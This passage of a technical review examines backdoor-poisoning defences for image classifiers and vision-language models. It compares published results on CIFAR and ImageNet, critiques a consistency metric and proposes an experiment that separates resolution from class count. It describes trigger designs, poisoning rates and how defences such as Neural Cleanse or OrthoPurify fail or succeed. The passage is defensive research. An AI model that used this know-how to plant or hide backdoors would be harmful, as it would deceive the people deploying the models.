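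If the final networks started from weights trained on clean ImageNet-1K data, they already had high accuracy and no backdoor before Meta-Sift selected anything. Brief fine-tuning on a small set would change little, even if some of the images were poisoned. The equal quotas also help by limiting the target class to 0.1% of the selection on ImageNet-1K, compared with 1% on CIFAR-100. In that case, the result would not show that Meta-Sift can turn poisoned ImageNet-1K data into a sound classifier. If the networks instead started from random weights and trained on a much larger selection, the result would be a real and surprising success.

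A simple control would be to fine-tune the same starting weights on a random selection of the same size, with equal numbers of images from each class. If CA and ASR were the same, the sifting would have contributed nothing. Counting the poisoned images in Meta-Sift's selection would test the sifting more directly, and training on that selection from random weights would show whether it is large enough to be useful.

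The starting weights matter less for the other defences' poor results, since their models were inaccurate or still backdoored either way. But the weights could affect why a defence failed, for instance if pretraining disturbed the loss signal that ABL relies on.

### A consistency score that rewards failure

Abad and colleagues also measure how much a defence's ASR varies between datasets. For each combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they take the defence's mean ASR over the datasets and calculate how far each dataset's ASR is from that mean. The mean absolute difference score (MADS) is the average of these distances:

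MADS = (1 / (E · D)) · Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|,

where E is the number of combinations, D the number of datasets and μₑ the mean ASR for combination e. A low score means that ASR is similar on every dataset.

MADS ignores CA and does not distinguish a consistently low ASR from a consistently high one. A defence that always leaves an ASR of 90% therefore gets a perfect score of zero, as does one that destroys every model in a way that stops it from ever predicting the target class.

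Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came closest to zero. Abad and colleagues report that PDB failed completely on ImageNet-1K and that the other two lost nearly all their accuracy. I-BAU did, but Trap and Replace kept a CA of 12–15%, which is far above the guessing rate of 0.1%, though too low to be useful. PDB has no ImageNet-1K results, so its score presumably reflects only the two easier datasets.

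Meta-Sift, by contrast, scores worse on consistency because it does well on ImageNet-1K. At a poisoning rate of 20%, its average ASR was 68.3% on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on ImageNet-1K, each about 33.5 percentage points from their mean. The averages for Trap and Replace were 17.5% and 11.7%, each 2.9 points from their mean. By this measure, Trap and Replace looks more than ten times as consistent, although its CA on ImageNet-1K was only 12.4%.

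A more useful summary would give each defence's highest attack success rate on any dataset, counting only models whose clean accuracy stays within a stated margin of the undefended baseline. It would list collapsed models and missing runs separately.

### Default settings and unfinished runs

Default settings may understate how well a defence works, as Abad and colleagues concede, and NAD is a clear example. It fine-tunes a network on clean images, which should not reduce a working ImageNet-1K classifier to guessing, yet its CA was 0.1% even without an attack. This is more likely due to unsuitable settings or a set-up error than to a basic inability to handle 1,000 classes.

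Lin and colleagues also applied NAD to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K with their universal backdoor, using 1% of the dataset as clean images and allowing CA to fall by no more than 2 points. NAD left the network usable but reduced ASR by only 5 to 7 points, while fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning reduced it by about 4 to 8 points. The limit on CA may have ruled out stronger settings, and some of the ASR may come from the trigger's effect on clean networks. Neither study therefore shows how well a carefully tuned NAD would work at this scale.

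The poor result for Scale-Up has more support. Lin and colleagues measured how well it separates triggered images from clean ones on ImageNet-1K. It scored between 0.44 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance level.

Unfinished runs are even weaker evidence, because a run that stops after ten hours shows that the method is slow on that hardware but does not measure its CA or ASR. A 24-hour limit would also exclude some methods that did well on 30 ImageNet classes. At the speeds measured there, adaptive splitting would need about ten days for ImageNet-1K on one V100. Decoupled training would need about 23 days with 100 label-free passes, and 85 days with 1,000. Abad and colleagues tested neither method, so the ImageNet-1K failures do not include the two strongest alternatives to ABL from the 30-class comparison.

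### OrthoPurify repairs a finished model

The best recent result on ImageNet comes from OrthoPurify, a post-training defence introduced in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. The paper mainly concerns models that describe images or answer questions about them, but it includes a test of ImageNet classification with CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network pretrained on images and text. There, OrthoPurify lowered ASR from 95.29% to zero with no loss of accuracy.

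The method assumes that the attacker implanted the backdoor while fine-tuning a public pretrained network. The defender first calculates ΔW, the difference between the backdoored weights W and the original pretrained ones. Next, the defender fine-tunes the pretrained network on a few clean examples, 64 by default, to see how its weights change without an attack. Most of the main directions of change are similar in the two cases, because both adapt the network to the same task. OrthoPurify treats any direction in ΔW that is more than 50° away from the clean ones as part of the backdoor. If the columns of a matrix D contain these directions, the repaired weights are

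W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

This undoes the changes along the suspicious directions and keeps the rest.

The calculation requires trustworthy pretrained weights, which a defender training from random weights on poisoned ImageNet-1K data does not have. OrthoPurify also starts from a model that already contains a backdoor, so its result does not show whether any training method could have prevented it.

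## Why results on small images may not carry over

A defence can look much worse or much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-class ImageNet subset. After Neural Cleanse, the BadNets patch attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.33% on CIFAR-10 and 32.22% on the subset. After ShrinkPad, the blended attack had an ASR of 55.71% on CIFAR-10 and 4.20% on the subset. The two tests differed in many ways besides image size, so these gaps may not be due to image size alone.

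### What changes along with the image size

The table lists the main differences between the two sets of experiments.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 32×32 | 224×224 |
| Classes | 10 | 30 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 1,298 |
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 94–95% | 80–82% |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 90 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 256 |
| Weight updates | about 78,000 | about 14,000 |
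| Patch trigger | 2×2 square | 32×32 logo |
| Blended trigger | cartoon | random noise |
| WaNet grid | 4×4 | 224×224 |

Higher resolution most directly affects defences that generate or compare whole images. *DEFUSE* (2026), which deals with image encoders trained without labels, tested a rival detector, DEDE, at 224×224 and found that it did badly. DEDE's inventors had worked at 64×64. *DEFUSE* attributes the poor result to DEDE generating much worse images at the higher resolution, which makes pixel-by-pixel distances unreliable. The results at the two resolutions come from different papers, so other differences may have contributed. Larger images also need a rescaled trigger.

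Having more classes can weaken an attack even without a defence. In the experiments for *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences, attacks were less effective on datasets with more classes, and complex data tended to need more conspicuous triggers. More classes may also make a defence reduce accuracy more. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a post-training defence that lowered ASR to 12% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes but reduced clean accuracy (CA) from 72% to 63%. The loss in CA was similar on a smaller face dataset with more than 1,000 people, so the paper attributes it to the number of classes rather than the size of the dataset. However, the defender had few clean images per class on both datasets, which could also explain the loss.

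The number of images per class matters even when a defence receives the same percentage of clean data on every dataset. Huang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 5% of each training set, which was 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, 65 on the ImageNet subset and 15 on their VGGFace2 subset.

Low baseline accuracy can hurt a defence, because clean images that are hard for the network to classify may look like poisoned ones, but it can also help. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks after a label-consistent attack, the networks' internal activations changed much more at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%. They suggest that fine-tuning had little left to correct at 5%, where the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% at 10%. Accuracy was probably lower at 10% because a clean-label attack at that rate poisons the whole target class. Still,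 if a network fits its ImageNet training images less well, fine-tuning might change it more and remove more of the backdoor.

The same architecture name can refer to different designs. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 keeps the full 32×32 grid in its first layers, while the ImageNet version reduces a 224×224 image to 56×56 before the first main block. This early reduction may blur a fine trigger. Larger networks also tend to be more vulnerable, as Abad and colleagues found in a 2023 study of triggers. The choice of network affects baseline accuracy too. On clean Tiny ImageNet data, Wu and colleagues measured 45% for a VGG-19 and 77% for a Vision Transformer.

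Training recipes affect how well the network learns the trigger. A network trained with a sixth as many weight updates may not fully learn a faint trigger. Random cropping on ImageNet sometimes removes a patch trigger, but when the patch remains, the network learns to recognise it at different sizes.

Finally, settings tuned on small images may not suit large ones. The best fine-tuning rate was ten times higher on the subset than on CIFAR-10. Loss thresholds may also transfer badly. A network that guesses evenly among K classes has a loss of ln K, which is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the loss on most clean images may never fall to the 0.5 threshold of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) during its first 20 passes, in which case the threshold would have no effect on those images.

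### Neural Cleanse and ShrinkPad

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ · Σm,

averaged over clean images x. The first term rewards a patch that sends the images to class t, and the second penalises large patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender treats it as the target class, adds the reconstructed patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, note that such methods depend heavily on how good the reconstruction is.

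ShrinkPad changes the test images, not the model. It shrinks each image by 10% and adds black pixels at the bottom and right to restore the original size, so the trigger no longer has the size and position that the network learned.

The table gives CA / ASR in per cent from the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

| Defence and attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | VGGFace2 subset |
|---|---|---|---|
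| Neural Cleanse, BadNets | 94.3 / 2.3 | 80.7 / 32.2 | 92.2 / 18.8 |
| Neural Cleanse, blended | 93.0 / 5.7 | 82.1 / 27.3 | 93.4 / 86.8 |
| Neural Cleanse, WaNet | 92.4 / 98.5 | 80.3 / 99.3 | 91.3 / 95.1 |
| ShrinkPad, BadNets | 90.3 / 10.3 | 66.1 / 45.6 | 77.6 / 61.5 |
| ShrinkPad, blended | 79.7 / 55.7 | 64.5 / 4.2 | 79.2 / 75.6 |
| ShrinkPad, WaNet | 74.8 / 85.6 | 63.7 / 3.6 | 78.6 / 30.1 |

Neural Cleanse has to search for a larger mask on large images, with 50,176 values instead of 1,024. This leaves more room for patterns that change the network's prediction without matching the real trigger. But the triggers also differed. A 2×2 square has only four pixels, so there is hardly a smaller pattern to find, whereas a fragment of the 1,024-pixel logo may be enough to activate the backdoor. If Neural Cleanse finds only that fragment, the network unlearns the fragment but can still react to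 the rest of the logo. This would fit the fall in ASR from 90% to 32% on the subset, which suggests that the method identified the right class but reconstructed the trigger imperfectly. Its failure against WaNet on all three datasets is easier to explain, since a patch cannot reproduce a warp.

ShrinkPad's results against the blended attack probably depend more on the trigger than on the number of pixels. The cartoon on CIFAR-10 consists of broad shapes that survive a 10% reduction. The random noise on the ImageNet subset varies from pixel to pixel, so shrinking averages much of it away. The same explanation fits WaNet, which was a smooth warp on CIFAR-10 and a fine jitter on the subset. The order was reversed against BadNets, perhaps because shrinking blurs a 2×2 square but leaves a 32×32 logo recognisable.

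The VGGFace2 results complicate both explanations. VGGFace2 and the ImageNet subset have the same image resolution and 30 classes each, and Huang and colleagues used the same attack settings on both. Yet the blended attack's ASR was 60 points higher on VGGFace2 after Neural Cleanse and 71 points higher after ShrinkPad, so resolution, class count and trigger texture cannot account for the gaps. For VGGFace2, the network was a DenseNet-121 instead of a ResNet-18, all the images showed faces, and there were fewer images per class. After Neural Cleanse, the blended attack's ASR was higher on datasets with fewer clean images per class, but the BadNets results don't follow that pattern.

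ShrinkPad's low ASRs on the ImageNet subset also came with a large drop in CA. Against the blended attack, CA fell by 18 points there and by 14 on CIFAR-10. In *Lite-BD* (2026), which shrinks images and then enlarges them again, stronger shrinking likewise lowered both accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10. Shrinking by 10% is therefore only one possible setting, and it may not be equally aggressive on every dataset. Even on CIFAR-10 alone, it lowered CA by 5 points under BadNets and 20 under WaNet.

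### Incompatibility clustering

Jin and colleagues ran their incompatibility clustering at 224×224 without adding classes, so their results are some of the best evidence on whether resolution or scale causes a failure.

The method assumes that training on poisoned images does not help a network classify clean ones, and that training on clean images does not help it classify poisoned ones. It trains a network briefly on a random quarter of the data, keeps the images with the lowest loss, trains on a quarter of those, and continues until about an eighth of the dataset is left. It sets this group aside and repeats the process on the remaining images. Ideally, each group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

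On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues split the data into eight groups three times. They trained a network on each of the 24 groups for 40 passes, and each network then predicted a label for every image. The method keeps an image if the most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half for its class. A final network then trains on the kept images, and the method readmits discarded images whose labels match that network's predictions.

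Most of their attacks relabelled images from one source class as one target class. They measured how often the trigger made the model assign the target class to a source-class image it had otherwise classified correctly, and counted a defence as successful if this rate was below 1%. The table leaves out attacks that scored below 1% even without a defence.

| Dataset and trigger | Pixels | Classes | Working attacks | Reduced below 1% |
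|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 3×3 pixels | 32×32 | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, 8×8 picture | 32×32 | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| GTSRB, up to 3×3 pixels | 32×32 | 43 | 16 | 9 |
| GTSRB, 8×8 picture | 32×32 | 43 | 19 | 17 |
| Imagenette, 5×5 patch | 224×224 | 10 | 23 | 20 |

The Imagenette experiments used the same settings as those on CIFAR-10. The defence succeeded in 21 of 24 scenarios, counting one in which the attack had failed even without a defence. Clean accuracy averaged 89.2%, compared with 91.0% without a defence. All three failures occurred at the highest level of poisoning, 20% of the source class. High resolution alone therefore does not make the defence fail, at least against a small patch on ten easy classes.

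In the 2025 re-evaluation by Abad and colleagues, BadNets still had an average ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 after incompatibility clustering, which appears to contradict earlier results. Averaged over attacks, ASR rose from 55.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.1% at 20%. Part of that rise may come from the mix of attacks, because clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 cannot use poisoning rates above 1%. Even with no attack, CA was 69%, about 11 points below that of an undefended model.

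CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same resolution, so neither dataset size nor resolution can explain this failure. The remaining possible explanations include the number of classes, the number of images per class, and the amount of poison. When classes are equal in size and an attack relabels 20% of one class as the target class, poisoned images make up at most a sixth of the target class. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-100 at the rates Abad and colleagues used, poisoned images make up between a third and 95% of the target class.

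The method cannot avoid keeping poisoned images at the higher poisoning rates. At 5%, the target class contains 500 clean images and 2,500 poisoned ones. The method always keeps the half with the lowest loss, or 1,500 images, so at least 1,000 of them are poisoned. The same attack on CIFAR-10 would leave 5,000 clean images in a class of 7,500, more than the 3,750 images the method would keep.

That arithmetic does not explain the 55.9% at a rate of 0.5%, where the clean images could still fill the protected half, but weak voting networks might. Each one trains on about 60 images per class on CIFAR-100, compared with about 625 on CIFAR-10. The defence still worked on Imagenette with only about 120 images per class, so having few images probably does harm only when the classes are also numerous or similar. The large loss of clean accuracy on clean data also suggests that the voting networks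 did poorly.

Results on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, do not show whether the method would work as well on high-resolution images. It did worse there than on CIFAR-10 when the triggers were small patches, but better when they were pictures. Jin and colleagues also used fewer, larger groups on GTSRB and skipped the final readmission step.

One test that would take little compute is to run the method on CIFAR-100 with 100 relabelled images, which is 20% of one class and 0.2% of the data. If the method succeeded, the amount of poison would be the likely cause of the published failure. If it failed, the classes would be the more likely cause.

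The method's ImageNet-1K runs did not finish within the ten-hour limit, as expected from the amount of training it needs. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the voters alone need as much training as 120 passes through the full dataset, and the final network needs up to 100 more. At the speed measured for ABL on the 30-class subset, 220 passes through ImageNet-1K would take about three days with a ResNet-18 on a V100 graphics card.

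Resolution may matter more for other methods. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes a post-training defence that needs a few clean images per class. These are its median ASRs against BadNets, in per cent.

| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 63.0 |

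The paper's conclusion that performance on Imagenette "closely aligns" with the other datasets is clearly wrong for BadNets. It holds for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image and had an ASR below 5% on Imagenette. The number of classes cannot explain the BadNets result, since Imagenette has ten and the defence did well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Resolution, patch size and the choice of network are all possible causes.

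### Many classes and hard clean images

No experiment has isolated how class count affects filters that look for unusual losses or outliers, but their rules suggest several problems.

Filters that treat high-loss images as suspect flag more clean images on a hard dataset. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and the network misclassifies 6% of the clean images on an easy task and 30% on a hard one. If a filter flags every image whose label differs from the network's prediction, and catches all the poison, it also flags 570 clean images on the easy task and 2,850 on the hard one. The poisoned share of the flagged images drops from 47% to 15%, and the defender loses many of the examples that are most useful for training the network.

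Treating low-loss images as suspect creates a different risk. If 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, at least half of the 1% that ABL unlearns must be clean. That is 250 images on CIFAR-10, equal to 5% of one class, but about 6,400 on ImageNet-1K, equal to about five whole classes. If most of these clean images came from the few easiest classes, the network could unlearn those classes completely.

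Outlier filters usually examine one class at a time, and some of their rules fail when classes are small. For example, Spectral Signatures suggests removing 1.5 times the largest expected number of poisoned images from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. For a poisoning rate of 0.5%, that means removing 375 of 5,000 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 375 of 500 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it would mean removing 9,600 images from classes that have about 1,300. Any implementation must therefore use a different rule on ImageNet-1K, and results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how well that rule works.

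Testing every class separately also produces more false alarms as the number of classes grows. If each clean class has a 2% chance of looking suspicious, the defender can expect 0.2 false alarms with 10 classes and 20 with 1,000.

Filters can fail even when a dataset has few classes. Activation Clustering and SCAn both failed when Qi and colleagues tried them on Imagenette. Weak triggers probably don't explain these failures, because the attacks used stronger triggers on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10.

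Broader benchmarks cannot separate these effects either. Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower defence effectiveness rating on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. They list 64×64 inputs for both Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, so input size would not explain the gap between those two. But CIFAR-100's original images are 32×32, and enlarging them adds no detail. Tiny ImageNet also has twice as many classes and lower baseline accuracy.

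### An experiment to separate the causes

No published backdoor study appears to vary resolution and class count separately on the same ImageNet images. Pang and colleagues came close, using ImageNet photographs reduced to Tiny ImageNet's resolution. They kept the total at 2,000 images and varied the number of classes. ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose, while CA hardly changed. But the defender used these unlabelled images to repair a CIFAR-10 model. The result shows that varied repair data can help, but it doesn't show how well a defence works on a task with more classes.

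The first half of a better experiment would vary only resolution. The evaluator would pick ten ImageNet classes at random and prepare each photograph at 32×32, 64×64 and 224×224 from the same original crop. A square trigger patch one eighth as wide as the image would be 4, 8 or 28 pixels across and always cover 1.56% of the image. For a whole-image trigger, the evaluator can use a random pattern of 32×32 cells, with each cell 1, 2 or 7 pixels wide.

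The evaluator should keep the trigger's share of the image fixed because Abad and colleagues (2023) found that trigger size affected ASR more than the poisoning rate did. The trigger's position should also stay the same, since it affected their results too. In the *TrojanZoo* experiments, transparency had a greater effect than size, so the trigger's opacity should not change either.

In a fourth version of the data, the evaluator shrinks the photographs to 32×32, enlarges them back to 224×224, and then adds the 28-pixel patch. The network, computation and trigger are the same as in the full-resolution test, and only the detail in the photographs differs. Using 32×32 images directly would also change the processing, because a standard ImageNet ResNet-18 reduces a 224×224 image to a final grid of 7×7 but a 32×32 image to a single cell. The CIFAR-10 variant of the network avoids that but has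 a different architecture. If a defence fails on the full-resolution images but works on the enlarged ones, detail is the cause. If it works on both but fails on the native 32×32 images, the cause is the size of the input or the way the network processes it.

All versions of the data need the same poisoned photographs, number of training passes, batch size and proportional cropping. The evaluator should run each defence first with its CIFAR-10 settings and then with an equal amount of tuning at every resolution. If tuning removes the difference in results, the settings caused it. Testing one defence against one attack takes 48 runs before tuning, because the evaluator trains on clean and poisoned copies of all four versions, with and without the defence, and trains three models for each combination.

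The second half would hold resolution at 64×64 and vary the classes. Every ImageNet class has at least 700 training images, so 700 images per class is a convenient number to hold fixed.

| Classes | Images per class | Total images | Relabelled images | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 700 | 70,000 | 350 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70,000 | 35 | 0.05% |
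| 1,000 | 700 | 700,000 | 350 | 0.05% |

The rows with 700 images per class show the effect of adding classes, but the total number of images grows too. The rows with 70 images per class let the evaluator vary either the number of classes or the total while holding the other fixed. The smaller sets should be subsets of the larger ones and share a target class, so that the evaluator can measure ASR on the same nine source classes in every set, as well as on all source classes.

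In every row, poisoned images make up a third of the target class, as they do in a typical CIFAR-10 test at 5%. Keeping that share fixed lowers the overall poisoning rate as the number of classes grows. With a fixed rate of 0.5% and 700 images per class, the share would rise from 5% to 33% to 83%. No design can hold both the share and the rate constant, so the evaluator should run both versions. In the rows with 35 relabelled images, the attack may fail even without a defence. Those rows would then need a stronger trigger, and the comparison rows would need the same one.

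Adding classes also lowers baseline accuracy. Comparing Imagenette with the harder Imagewoof can help separate that effect.

The 1,000-class row needs little computation at this resolution. With the same network, one pass through the data takes roughly as much computation as 57,000 images at 224×224, less than half a pass through ImageNet-100. However, the effects of resolution and class count may not simply add up. A filter might work on 224×224 images and with 1,000 classes separately but fail when the two are combined, so at least one attack should also run with 1,000 classes at full resolution.
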